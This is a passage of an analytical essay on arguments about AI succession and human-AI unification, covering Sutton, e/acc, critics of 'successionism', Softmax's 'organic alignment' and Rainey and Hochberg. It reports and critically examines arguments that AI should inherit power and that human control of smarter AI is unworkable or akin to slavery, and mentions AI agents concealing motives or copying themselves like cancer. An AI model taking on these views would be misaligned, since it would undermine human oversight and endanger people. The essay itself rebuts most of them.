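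Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if it falls to one. He admits that these figures are guesswork.

The figures do not fit well with the rest of Caplan's chapter, where he says that a world government seems likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries. If "likely" means a chance above one half, and a world government leaves only one independent country, then his 25% figure for that case implies an overall risk above 12.5%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, he would have to put the chance of only one country remaining at about 20% or less.

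The 25% also covers every way the world might become one country, including conquest by a dictator. A federation of democracies formed by consent might be much safer. Caplan's comparison therefore does not show that every move from many countries to one would multiply the danger by 250.

Bostrom also raises this danger, and he suggests that a good singleton could reduce it by keeping a variety of societies within its borders. But a singleton can control evolution for long only if nobody can overthrow it. Bostrom thinks that surveillance and mind-control technology might make a singleton permanently stable, but the same technology would protect a tyrant who took control of it.

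## Richard Sutton: AI succession as inevitable and welcome

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. He thinks AI, or people who enhance themselves with it, will inevitably take over from present-day humanity. Hendrycks fears something similar and wants to prevent it, whereas Sutton wants people to welcome it. Sutton's cosmic story is as grand as Stewart's, but he draws nearly the opposite political advice from it, because he opposes central control of AI.

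### Four steps to succession

In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton bases his forecast on four claims:

1. Humanity has no dominant government or organisation, and no agreed view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

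Sutton concludes that "succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans is inevitable". Including "or augmented humans" makes the claim easier to defend but less informative, because it then covers both a world in which machines have displaced everybody and one in which people have better memories but otherwise live much as they do now. He accepts that some of the possible outcomes are bad, although three months earlier he had called the development of AI an "unalloyed good", according to *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), the National University of Singapore's account of a lecture.

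The first claim matters because it means nobody can stop the research on everyone's behalf. But it describes the world today, and in the Singapore lecture Sutton suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades to create. If Bostrom is right that a singleton will probably form, the first claim could become false before the others come true. Governments could also restrict research without agreeing on much else, as rivals did when they signed treaties on nuclear weapons. Sutton has a good reason to think that stopping the research would be hard, but he hasn't shown that succession is inevitable.

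The fourth claim is plausible when the gap in intelligence is very large. Humans largely decide what happens to chimpanzees, although the cleverest humans seldom run countries. A species can lose power without dying out. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas told Sutton in 2023 that history contains virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, and Sutton agreed. This is too reassuring, because people hunted the moa and Steller's sea cow to extinction without wanting to eliminate them.

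### From dust to designed minds

Sutton sees succession as part of a much longer history. Dust gathered into stars, stars made planets, and planets can give rise to life. He calls plants, animals and people replicators, meaning that they can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. Now people are starting to design minds, and those minds may design others. Sutton calls this a "major transition" and one of the four great stages of the universe.

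Sutton uses the term differently from biologists, since nothing in his story joins to form a larger individual. His stages, like Julian Huxley's phases, are changes in how new things come about. His story therefore gives us no reason to expect AI systems to merge.

The contrast between replication and design is also less clear than it sounds. Sutton wants to build agents that learn even their concepts from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview about his new company, Oak Lab, he says that nobody can specify the right concepts in advance because they depend on the world the agent lives in. Engineers might then understand the learning method perfectly but understand the resulting mind not much better than parents understand a child's. Sutton also expects people to copy trained robots rather than teach each one from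 scratch. If the copies then learn different things and people copy some of them more than others, Lewontin's conditions for natural selection will still hold, so Hendrycks's concerns would apply in an age of design too.

### Pride, courage and choice

Sutton (2026) moves from prediction to approval most clearly in the abstract of *The future of AI*, a talk given at the University of California, Los Angeles. He suggests seeing AI as an "inevitable next big step" for the universe, and thinks that if we see it that way, we should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

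Sutton's step from "inevitable" to "embrace" depends on an unstated value premise, something like "people should embrace whatever big step comes next", which is false as a general rule. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, which is a big and inevitable step in the development of the solar system, but nobody thinks we should be proud of it.

Courage would be useful even if the outcome were terrible, but pride only makes sense if people have achieved something good. Sutton's reason for pride, as he tells Patel, is that people have been trying to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and creating intelligence would be a great success for that project. This is an attractive value premise, but it supports pride in the discovery rather than in the succession, just as a physicist could be proud of helping to explain nuclear fission and still be horrified by Hiroshima.

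Sutton also asks people to step back from being human and take "the point of view of the universe". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used almost the same phrase to express impartiality, the idea that one individual's good matters no more than another's. In Sidgwick's sense, taking this view would require us to count the welfare of everyone alive today as fully as that of any successor. Sutton uses the phrase to point out how large the change is, but a large change can be for the worse.

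Sutton doesn't claim that anyone must approve of AI succession because of the facts. He tells Patel that "it's our choice" whether to celebrate AIs as our offspring or be horrified by them, though he finds it puzzling that people could choose something they feel so strongly about. Hume's complaint therefore applies to him less than the abstract suggests. But we still need a reason to choose one attitude over the other, and regarding an AI as a child doesn't make it treat people well.

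Patel objected that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, but we would not happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over states or atom bombs, and that he is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian unhappy with the tsar still had good reason to ask what kind of change the Bolsheviks wanted. I think Patel is right. If things are bad now, more alternatives would be improvements, but we still have to check whether a particular alternative is one of them.

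Sutton then warned against "entitlement", the feeling that things should always go well for us because we were here first. He thinks people who insist on their own plan for the whole future will end up fighting one another, and that change should be voluntary. His preference for voluntary change is probably his most appealing value premise, but it fits badly with his forecast. If people cannot agree on how to run the world, many will not agree to succession either. They might be free to refuse a brain implant, but they could not opt out of living in a world where much more intelligent beings held power.

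### Many minds without a centre

Sutton's political advice is to resist centralised control of AI. In NUS's account, he says that many calls for safety are really calls for such control, and he fears that central authorities would abuse their power or slow everyone down. Caplan worries about world government for similar reasons. Sutton prefers decentralised cooperation, and *AI fear exaggerated* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2025) describes him offering it as an alternative to a common purpose. He also co-founded the Openmind Research Institute, which gives its research away so that no country can control it. These efforts are consistent with thinking that succession is inevitable, because he is trying to influence the form it takes.

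A divided world is also the first step in Sutton's forecast. A world government with a settled policy might ban the research, and then the second and third steps could fail. His argument gives no reason why the division should end, so anyone who expects AI to become unified cannot simply borrow it.

Sequoia Capital's interviewer asked Sutton whether his project would lead to a single mind that could do everything. Sutton said there would be a single design but many minds. His co-founder Khurram Javed explained that the world contains infinitely many things to learn, so no one system could learn them all. He added that the two largest systems could not model each other, since each would be as complex as the other. This is a good argument against an all-knowing AI, but it doesn't rule out a singleton, which only has to be strong enough to prevail over its rivals.

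Sutton raised a more serious difficulty for unification in the interview with Patel. An AI might send copies of itself to study different subjects and then merge what they had learned into one central mind. He thinks this would be very powerful but dangerous, because the returning knowledge might contain viruses or hidden goals that could change or destroy the central mind. He does not know whether such merging will work. A unified AI could therefore face the problem of cheats, which Stewart thinks every cooperative group has to solve, within its own thinking.

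If the most intelligent things gain power over the rest, as Sutton argues in his fourth claim, then the most intelligent AI should gain power over other AIs and might become the central authority he opposes. He could reply that many weaker AIs would cooperate to prevent this. But then people and weaker AIs might also cooperate to keep power away from the most intelligent AIs, and succession would no longer be inevitable.

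Stewart and Sutton both expect a great step in evolution, but Stewart thinks we should respond with global governance, while Sutton thinks we should resist central control. Even if they are right about the step, that would not settle whether we should want one AI or many. The answer depends partly on how often central authorities abuse their power and whether independent AIs can keep the peace.

### Effective accelerationism and the "will of the universe"

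Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology and the economy to advance as fast as possible. Sutton recommends an attitude, but *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) goes further and tries to find a goal for human action in physics. Jezos and bayeslord are pseudonyms.

Jezos and bayeslord start from a theorem about systems that are not in equilibrium. In a simple form, the theorem is that a process is e^(ΔS/k) times as likely as its exact reverse, where ΔS is the entropy produced (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless) and k is Boltzmann's constant. Because k is tiny, the ratio is enormous for anything we can see, which is why broken eggs do not reassemble themselves. The physicist Jeremy England used results of this kind to suggest that matter with an outside source of energy, such as sunlight, may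 rearrange itself to absorb and spread that energy better. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy. They regard evolution, intelligence and capitalism as products of this tendency.

The physics does not support such a broad forecast. The theorem compares a process with its reverse, such as an egg breaking with an egg reassembling, not a fast-growing civilisation with a slow-growing one. England's work does compare different outcomes, but their likelihood also depends on how easily matter can reach them.

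Near the beginning, the authors describe matter as turning free energy into entropy. By the time they say that they want to follow the "will of the universe", they describe civilisations as turning free energy into "utility" instead. The change matters, since a forest fire produces a lot of entropy and is usually of little use to anyone. The theorem is only about entropy, so the claim that the universe favours utility is the authors' own addition.

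One reader replied with the example of a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because her body will provide nutrients for younger living things. The doctor may be right about the nutrients, but that is no reason to let the woman die. Jezos and bayeslord do better when they argue that keeping the human form would be counterproductive "if one seeks to increase the amount of intelligence in the universe", because they state their goal openly and treat technology as a means to it. People who care more about whether intelligent beings are happy or kind can reject that goal without disputing any physics.

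The authors also oppose top-down control, arguing that regulators cannot model a complex society and that corruption at the top spreads downwards. To support competition, they cite Fisher's fundamental theorem, which links the speed of adaptation to variation in fitness. The theorem follows from the Price equation if copying is exact and the trait is the number of copies: Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄. If half of a population leaves 9 copies each and half leaves 11, the average rises from 10 to 10.1 in one generation. If the numbers are 5 and 15, it rises to 12.5. More variation does mean faster adaptation, but "fitness" here means leaving more copies. If AI systems that cut corners leave more copies, more variation will help them spread faster.

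Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the worry that the future might belong to intelligent machines that feel nothing, because they think conscious systems will have an evolutionary advantage. They provide no evidence for this, and Bostrom doubts it in his example of uploads that outsource their thinking. Their movement also matters only if growth would be slower without it. They say regulation can slow growth, so they treat its speed as open to choice. This view is close to the AI company Mechanize's claim that people can only hasten or delay the future.

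### Who counts as "us"?

Critics call some of these views "successionism". *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) quotes a Vox definition of successionists as people who regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand the world over to it even if people went extinct. This definition only partly fits Sutton. Speaking to the 2023 audience that Rifat describes, he said that people should not resist the rise of AI and that treating powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. But when an interviewer suggested in 2026 that humans might become irrelevant, Sutton said he did not think that was true at all.

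In 2003, the political scientist Charles Rubin criticised earlier writers who expected machines to replace biological humans and welcomed the prospect, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, published in The New Atlantis, he called them "extinctionists" and objected that they presented this outcome as both necessary and desirable without showing that it was either.

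Rubin thought "if 'we' don't build the machines, 'they' will" was a thin argument for necessity. He pointed to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which people who fear that machines are the next stage of evolution destroy most of them. Rubin admitted that refusing might be hard, but he held that as long as it is possible, people have to ask what good the replacement would do.

Rubin questioned whether this future was desirable, asking whom the writers meant by "we". Kurzweil wrote that "we will be software", but Moravec conceded that people who moved into machines would have to gradually discard their memories and interests to keep up with competitors. If so, the promised immortality would go to somebody else. This objection is weaker against Sutton, who offers people a parent's pride, not immortality. But Rubin also asked why the machines should treat us as parents rather than prey, and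 Sutton has only a partial answer. He wants AIs to grow up in a world where cooperation is natural, which might help while they still have something to gain from cooperating with us.

More recent critics warn against reducing what matters to a quantity such as complexity. One standard measure of a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and random noise scores highest. A universe full of noise would contain nothing that anyone cares about, so people who praise complexity must care about something else. Defenders can answer that this only rules out bad definitions. Someone might come to know a particular AI, find it wiser and kinder than most people, and be glad to leave the world to it without having any formula in mind. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes approval depend on knowing the AI first, and nobody can know a successor that does not exist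 yet.

Defenders also accuse their critics of assuming without argument that only human descendants count as "us". They argue that people living ten thousand years from now might share no more of our values than an AI would. Jezos and bayeslord add that it is "awfully anthropocentric" to insist on human successors, and compare this to believing that the Earth is the centre of the universe. The comparison is poor because geocentrism was a mistake about astronomy, whereas preferring human successors is more like a mother caring more about her own children than about other people's, which is not a mistake.

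The accusation is stronger against a critic who would accept any human future and no AI future. Patel's example of the Nazis shows that being human does not make a successor welcome, and by the same reasoning, an AI successor may not be unwelcome just because it is an AI. But critics can base their objection on the roughly eight billion people alive today rather than on distant descendants. Those people want to go on living, and a plan that might kill them needs a justification no matter who comes afterwards.

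Some critics go further and say that people may defend humanity's place in the world without proving that it is best for the universe. Defenders of succession reply that AI companies, or AIs themselves, could then pursue their own goals with equally little justification. The cases differ somewhat, because a right to keep what you have does not include a right to take what belongs to others. But people could also lose power gradually through ordinary trade and competition, without anyone violating their rights, and a right to self-defence would do little to prevent that.

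Torres thinks the label is misleading, because many people who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to take over, as long as these are transformed versions of themselves. On this view, the two groups disagree about who should take over, and neither is defending humans as they are now.

By late 2026 the debate had moved on to "handoverism", which Parekh (2026), in *AI: "Handoverism"*, defines as the idea that humanity "will, or should" give AI control of its future. This definition covers both a prediction and a recommendation. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a developer at a big AI company who holds something like the prediction without much enthusiasm for the recommendation. He said that rule by a superintelligence was not his preferred outcome, but he could see no other option and it was better than everyone dying. Such resignation may be easier to live with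 than fear, and *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that successionist ideas spread partly because they relieve such distress, though this doesn't affect whether they are true.

In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reports that Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has denied that he or his company supports handoverism, which Williams defines as giving control to "some sort of all-powerful AI". Williams argues that Amodei's writings and other Anthropic leaders' statements suggest otherwise. Sutton too expects AI to end up with most of the power, but his objections to central authority would apply to an all-powerful AI as much as to a human world government.

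## Softmax: multicellular life as a model for joining humans and AI

Softmax is a small San Francisco company that wants AI systems and people to cooperate somewhat like cells in an animal. Its chief executive, Emmett Shear, co-founded the video-streaming site Twitch and ran OpenAI for a few days in 2023. He started Softmax with David Bloomin, an engineer, and Adam Goldstein, who had researched cell signalling in a university laboratory and now sits on the board, according to Softmax's *Who we are*.

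Softmax's plan depends on small units joining into larger ones, which never happens in Sutton's history of the universe. The founders treat the evolution of animals as a method worth copying, but they do not argue that people and AI are bound to merge. Their value premise is that belonging to a flourishing whole is good for its parts.

### The plan

AI researchers usually call an AI "aligned" if it does what its developers or users want. *Align to flourish*, Softmax's April 2025 mission statement, defines alignment as sharing fundamental goals. "Organic alignment" happens when individuals who depend on one another take on the common goal of their group's healthy development and flourishing. The main example is the body. Liver and muscle cells do different work, but on this account they share the deeper goal of the organism's flourishing, and together they make a new individual with goals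 of its own. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs, forests, families and nations.

The company intends to start with AI agents in simple, game-like worlds. If small groups of agents learn to align with each other, each group should form a larger and more capable agent. Those larger agents would then learn to align with one another, and the cycle would repeat until some agents could enter organic alignment with humans.

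It is unclear how far the joining would go. Softmax's mission is alignment among "all people, both human and digital", which sounds like a single whole. But Shear regards endless growth as a form of cancer, and he thinks an AI that tries to become a singleton already has it. Agarwal (2026), in *Red Button, Blue Button*, an essay for Softmax, also thinks many agents with limited power may be safer than one enormous intelligence. Such a world would resemble a well-run society more than an animal, and people would probably keep much more of their independence.

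Softmax describes cells as learning to come together, but an animal's cells never lived apart, and their shared genes leave them little reason to compete. Humans and AI systems would start out separate and unrelated. A closer precedent is the slime mould, whose independent cells gather when food is scarce and sometimes cheat, or the bacterium that became the mitochondrion. The example of forests is also doubtful, because a 2023 review of field research by Karst, Jones and Hoeksema found little support for the popular idea that trees help one another through underground fungi.

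### Games that reward cooperation

Softmax's experiments grew out of a project called Metta AI, which studies how cooperation emerges among many learning agents. Bloomin's *Metta Learning* describes giving agents a share of one another's rewards, an idea borrowed from how helping evolves among relatives. In a simple version, an agent receives a fraction r of whatever its partner earns. It gains by helping whenever rB > C, where B is the points its partner wins and C is the points it gives up. This is Hamilton's rule with points in place of offspring. If r is 0.5, the agent should give up one point to win its partner three, because its share is 1.5 points. It should refuse if its partner would win only 1.5, because its share would be 0.75.

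In nature, relatedness (r) depends on ancestry, but in these simulations the programmer chooses it. Agents that help under these rules are doing what their rewards favour, so the harder test is whether they keep helping strangers whose rewards they do not share. According to TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025), Shear compared the company's work to pharmaceutical research, in which discovery comes long before a product. At that time, the simulations used small agents trained by trial and error, not language models.

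Softmax's *The Alignment League Benchmark* describes a later attempt to measure how good a teammate an agent is. In its first game, *Cogs vs Clips*, agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid. They have to gather resources, manage energy and recapture facilities from a hostile swarm, and no Cog can do all this alone. They can communicate only by moving and showing emoji, so they have to guess what their teammates are trying to do. Softmax puts agents into random teams, gives each team one score, and looks for agents whose teams do unusually well. For example, if teams with a certain agent average 60 points and similar teams without it average 50, that agent is a good teammate, even if it gathers little itself.

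This is a sensible way to measure skill at cooperating. However, TBPN Digest reports that Shear himself distinguishes the capacity to align from actually being aligned. The game mostly tests the capacity, and a con artist also has to be good at working out what other people want. Softmax planned later games in which humans would also play and agents would have to develop shared goals and values.

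Softmax has since retired the original game package in favour of a successor called Coworld, according to the package's download page, PyPI's *cogames* (2026). The company now runs leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents. According to Softmax's *Platform overview*, a participant builds a program to play a game, uploads it and studies its matches. *Cogs vs Clips* is still available. Softmax's *Division standings* also lists a negotiation game for language models, in which the players talk, give each other tokens called Hearts and elect a Consul, who taxes everybody and divides the proceeds. The player with the most Hearts at the end wins.

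That game might teach an agent a lot about bargaining. But it has a single winner, so an ally is useful only until the last round, whereas a liver and a heart depend on each other for as long as the body lives.

Softmax has published little evidence about whether its approach works. Its *Essays and research* page lists eight pieces dated from March 2025 to October 2026, and no experimental results appear in their titles or summaries. Nothing there indicates that a group of agents has yet formed a larger agent, the step the rest of the plan depends on.

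Agarwal discusses an informal test of existing language models based on an online poll in which everybody presses a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Pressing red always keeps you safe, but if 49% of people press blue, 49% die. Agarwal reports that models often chose blue when they answered quickly and moved towards red when they reasoned for longer, though small changes in wording could alter the answer. The essay proposes training agents among other agents and rewarding them for finding cooperation that lasts. The models' answers help explain why somebody might want this training, but they cannot show that it would succeed.

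### The case against control

Softmax calls the usual approach to AI safety "hierarchical alignment", because it puts a person or a set of rules in charge of the AI. This works until the person or the rules are wrong. A cleverer AI will more often be right when it disagrees with its controller. So Softmax argues that control works less well as AI becomes more powerful and people need that control more.

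A reply on Softmax's behalf in the discussion of *Alignment first intelligence later* applies this to rules and to obedience. Any fixed set of rules is a simplified model of what is good, so it breaks down in situations very different from those its makers had in mind. An AI that obeys somebody's every wish will eventually misunderstand a good one or carry out a bad one.

In The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?*, Shear reduces the options for powerful AI to four. A powerful tool that nobody controls is dangerous, and so is one that somebody does control, since few people are wise enough to have that much power. A powerful being that does not care about people is dangerous too. The remaining option is a powerful being that does care about them. He adds that if an AI is a being, steering it while it has no way to steer back is slavery.

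Shear is right that obedience is not enough, because a perfectly obedient AI would also obey a tyrant. The argument about cleverness is weaker, because greater intelligence makes an AI more likely to be right about facts, but a better judge of what to do only if its aims are good. A chemist may know far more about poisons than her manager, but the manager should not defer to her if she wants to poison somebody. Control is mainly useful as protection in case an AI has bad aims, so it would be rash to give it up before people can tell whether an AI really cares about them.

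A group can also be wrong. If a nation is fighting an unjust war, a citizen who shares its goals more deeply is more dangerous.

In the same conversation, Séb Krier of Google DeepMind agreed with Shear that nobody should permanently fix a few values. But his example of how people handle this was liberal democracy, which lets people with different views live together and argue. Citizens of a democracy need some common rules but not a common fundamental goal. Democracy is therefore an alternative to both the controller and the organism, and it requires much less of its members than a body requires of its cells.

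### What the parts give up

A liver cell isn't aware that it is part of an organism, so its "goal" of helping the organism flourish is a metaphor. But biologists can measure what happens to the cell, and belonging to an organism often harms a cell severely.

Some cells die as a normal part of development. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* produces 1,090 body cells as it develops into an adult hermaphrodite, and 131 of them destroy themselves on a fixed schedule, leaving 959. Human fingers separate because the cells between them die. Sender and Milo estimated in 2021 that an adult human body replaces about 330 billion cells every day. Red blood cells, roughly four-fifths of the body's cells, have lost their nucleus, can never divide, and last about four months.

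Cells also tend to become simpler when they live as part of a larger organism. In *A complexity drain on cells in the evolution of multicellularity* (2002), McShea found that the cells of animals and land plants have fewer kinds of internal parts than complex cells that live alone. A *Paramecium*, a single-celled pond organism, has thousands of beating hairs for swimming, a groove for taking in food, tiny darts, and pumps that expel water, while a human fat cell is mostly a drop of fat. McShea suggested that once the whole organism takes over feeding, movement and defence, natural selection favours cells that don't use resources on parts they no longer need.

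The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost even more. Its free-living relatives typically have thousands of genes, and the fewest known in any of them is about 1,350. A human mitochondrion has 37, and only 13 of those code for proteins. It uses more than 1,100 kinds of protein, so about 99% of them come from genes in the cell's nucleus. Some of the bacterium's genes moved there, and many disappeared.

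Insect colonies are a better test of Softmax's idea, because their members are separate animals whose interests differ. Honeybee workers cannot mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs that develop into males. Suppose a queen has mated with ten males who fathered equal numbers of workers. On the scale used in Hamilton's rule, a worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own son, 0.25 to the queen's son and 0.15 to another worker's son. Her genes therefore spread best if she lays eggs herself and stops her sisters from laying. Workers do eat most of the eggs that other workers lay.

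Wenseleers and Ratnieks, in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006), compared egg-laying by workers, and the destruction of those eggs by nestmates, in the honeybee and nine species of wasp. Fewer workers tried to lay eggs in species where nestmates destroyed a larger share of them. Closer kinship among the workers did not explain the difference. In honeybee colonies with a queen, where policing removes nearly all of the workers' eggs, only about one worker in a thousand has active ovaries.

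This partly supports Softmax, because the workers police each other without a ruler, so a group can evidently keep its members cooperating without a hierarchy. But the policing here works by making disobedience pointless, which is still a kind of control. If a human society stopped most women from having children by destroying their embryos, nobody would call this good for the women merely because their neighbours enforced it.

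### What the parts gain

Joining a group can save a cell's life. In 1998 Boraas, Seale and Boxhorn reported adding a predator to a culture of the single-celled alga *Chlorella*. The alga soon began to form clumps, and within a few dozen generations colonies of eight cells had become the usual form. The predator could hardly eat these colonies, and each cell still touched the water and could feed. Cells in a human body also get warmth, a steady supply of food and oxygen, and an immune system. Most nerve cells live as long as the person does. A lone honeybee soon dies in freezing weather, but a colony can survive the winter by clustering over its stores of honey.

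The mitochondrion's ancestor did very well too, if success means leaving descendants. They now live in nearly all animals, plants and fungi.

But that kind of success is different from a good life. On Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear*, Shear remarked that once language had let humans take over the planet, other creatures had better hope to be "inside the thing that humans like". Chickens are inside it, and their genes have spread enormously. People keep more than 20 billion of them, far more than their wild ancestors could ever have numbered. Their lives are mostly miserable, though, and most of those raised for meat die in crowded sheds at about six weeks old.

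The biological record supports the claim that belonging to a whole often helps the parts' genes to spread. It can't show that belonging is good for the parts in the sense people care about, because cells and mitochondria, as far as anyone knows, feel nothing. For the same reason, the 131 cells that die in the roundworm have not been wronged.

Evidence about people is more useful to Softmax. Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton combined 148 studies in 2010 and found that people with stronger social relationships had about 50% higher odds of surviving the study period. This may be partly because healthy people find it easier to keep friends, but few would deny that families and friendships usually make life better. However, members of these groups have lives and aims of their own and belong to several groups at once, so the evidence supports the value of company and tells us little about whether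 people would benefit from becoming parts of a larger agent.

### Parasites, cancers and coups

Soon after Softmax announced its plan, a commenter on *Alignment first intelligence later* raised two objections. The first was that human groups align organically, and they have produced leaders like Stalin and Mao. The second was that AI systems that had aligned with one another might come to regard humans as parasites on the larger whole. The commenter found no answer from Softmax to either objection.

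Agarwal later conceded most of the first point. A cooperative world of many agents would mirror the alignment of bodies, packs and societies, which Agarwal admits "is not necessarily a good thing". The record of such alignment includes cancer, mass slavery, factory farming and the risk of nuclear war. AI agents might also learn to conceal their motives faster than people can learn to detect them. Agarwal argues that a world of many AI agents may be coming anyway, so it would be better if they knew how to cooperate. This argument is more modest than the one in the mission statement and probably stronger, since it doesn't depend on the analogy with multicellular life.

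The objection about parasites is harder to answer. Softmax bases its work on the claim that the same kinds of agents stay aligned with people and with one another. But soldiers and members of criminal gangs can be devoted to their comrades and merciless to everyone else. A group can also turn on its own members. Honeybee workers feed the colony's males all summer, while the males may still mate with a queen, and then drive them out to die in autumn.

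Softmax's own account of alignment strengthens this worry, because in that account organic alignment arises among individuals who depend on each other. Softmax's *Research that inspires us* describes trade between strangers as a starting point from which care can grow. If AI systems eventually do everything people do, and do it better, people will depend on them, but they may not depend on people. Softmax also plans for AI agents to form working groups with one another before humans join, so those groups will already have learned to manage without us. Shear hopes that AI will care about people for their own sake, as parents care for a baby who can do nothing in return. That is possible, but human parents evolved to love their children, and Softmax would have to produce a similar attachment by training.

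Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In a Twitter exchange, he compared its failures to cancers and those of hierarchical alignment to coups. Under organic alignment, every agent has to keep aligning itself, so one may go wrong at any moment, and the group needs an equivalent of the immune system to deal with it. The advantage is that a cancer begins with a single cell, which the body often destroys before it spreads, whereas a successful coup transfers everything under central control at once.

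The distinction is useful, but a failure can begin as one kind and become the other. Stalin gained influence through ordinary posts within the Communist Party, then used the party to control the country.

Cancer is also a discouraging model. About one person in five develops it in their lifetime, even though the body's cells are close genetic copies and animals have had more than 600 million years to evolve defences. Those defences improved because animals with poor ones died young and left fewer offspring. A civilisation joined with AI would have no such population behind it, so a single cancer could end it. A tumour usually takes years to become dangerous, but an AI could copy itself across thousands of computers in hours, and the defenders would have to be at least as fast.

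### What people have at stake

When a cell dies for the good of the body, copies of its genes survive in the eggs or sperm. A person sacrificed for a larger whole gets nothing comparable. Nobody else can continue that person's friendships or live the rest of their life, and the survival of a few relatives, let alone of an AI, doesn't make up for the loss. People can also suffer and dread what is coming, and Spencer thought a society's members should come first simply because only they can feel.

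Softmax holds that wholes are as real as their parts: "Ant nests are as real as ants." That may be true, but a thing can be real without having any welfare to protect. Until there is some reason to think that a group of humans and AI systems would have feelings of its own, its "flourishing" can matter only for what it does for the members. Shear has said that in organic alignment the members keep their individual identity while finding a role in the greater whole. That is a good thing to promise, but it comes from Shear's values and not from the biology, since the mitochondrion did not keep its identity.

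People can also leave, which Caplan saw as a reason for governments to treat them well. A liver cell lacks this protection because it can't live outside the body. If joining with AI made people unable to live without it, they would lose the protection too, even if the whole treated them well at first. Softmax relies on mutual dependence to produce alignment, so it would need to explain how people could depend on the whole and still be free to leave.

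It is also unclear who would correct the whole when it was wrong. Shear believes in moral progress, and gives the discovery that slavery is wrong as an example. The people who argued this to slaveholding societies were badly out of alignment with them. In 1837 a mob in Illinois killed Elijah Lovejoy, a newspaper editor, for printing attacks on slavery. A body does well to destroy cells that stop obeying its signals, because such cells are often becoming cancerous and never correct the body's mistakes. A society that treated its members the same way would have killed more people like Lovejoy and kept its slaves for longer. Agarwal seems to see this, and wants AI to help maintain the conditions under which "future disagreement is still survivable". The immune system Shear has in mind would then have to distinguish dissidents from members who harm the whole as cancers do, which an animal's immune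 system never has to do.

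## Rainey and Hochberg: humans and AI as one evolutionary individual

Paul Rainey studies microbial evolution at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology in Plön, Germany, and Michael Hochberg is an evolutionary biologist at the University of Montpellier. They ask whether a union of humans and AI could evolve, whereas Softmax is trying to build one. Rainey has worked out the conditions under which such a union would count as a new individual, and a single AI running the whole world would not meet them.

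### A partnership nobody planned

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) argue that as people and AI come to depend on each other more, they could begin to function as one whole on which natural selection acts. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology lists some early signs: AI already influences people's choice of partner, their careers and their access to education, and people train AI, which then changes how people behave. As people rely on AI to remember and decide things, they may find it harder to manage without it.

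Suppose that people who work badly with AI eventually struggle to find partners or afford children. Selection would then favour people who work well with it. Similarly, adults in herding societies who could digest milk tended to leave more descendants, but nobody thinks a herder and a cow became one individual. Rainey and Hochberg therefore need to show more than dependence to establish that humans and AI could become one.

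Rainey and Hochberg mainly compare the union of humans and AI to the complex cell. Humans would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the centre for information. In the article's opening, which Bownds (2025) reprints in a blog post, they imagine a worldwide AI that is "diffuse in structure, nonreplicating, yet unified in function". Nobody would have to design it as a whole, because competition and economic pressure might favour systems that spread through society and coordinate people well.

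### What a whole needs before selection can act on it

Two years earlier, Rainey (2023) had explained in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* what such a whole would need. Hendrycks applies Lewontin's conditions to AI systems alone, but Rainey requires combinations of humans and AI to meet them. The combinations must themselves have offspring that resemble them, and differences among the combinations must affect how many offspring each leaves.

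It is hard to see how wholes could start to meet these conditions, because selection among wholes cannot begin until they reproduce, and reproduction is so complicated that it probably has to evolve by natural selection. Rainey's answer is "ecological scaffolding", in which the surroundings supply what the wholes lack. He imagines a pond where cells can get enough oxygen only by clinging to reeds at the surface. Each reed acquires a mat of cells, and when one mat sinks, cells from another drift over and start a new one. The mats now have offspring, although no cell has evolved a way of making a mat reproduce.

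Dave Rogers and Ellen McConnell tested the idea for Rainey's paper with two types of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green. They put equal numbers of each into 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they kept 30 of these communities, discarded the rest, and started two new communities from each one they kept. In one version they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, and in the other they chose at random. After 35 rounds, the randomly chosen communities had all turned green, because green cells grow faster. The communities chosen for their mixture still contained both types, because selection among whole communities had held back the green cells.

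Rainey suggests that a society could build a scaffold for humans and AI by requiring everyone to carry an AI device and copying the algorithms from parents' devices to their children's. In 2023 he called such transitions "likely" and thought they might arise without anyone intending them. He also worried about malevolent manipulation. A government that decided which families could reproduce with which AI would treat its citizens much as Rogers and McConnell treated their bacteria.

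Rainey described some of these transitions as "imminently realizable", but only the scaffold could be in place soon. The experiment's 35 rounds took 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take about a thousand years. AI would become unrecognizable long before selection on families had much effect.

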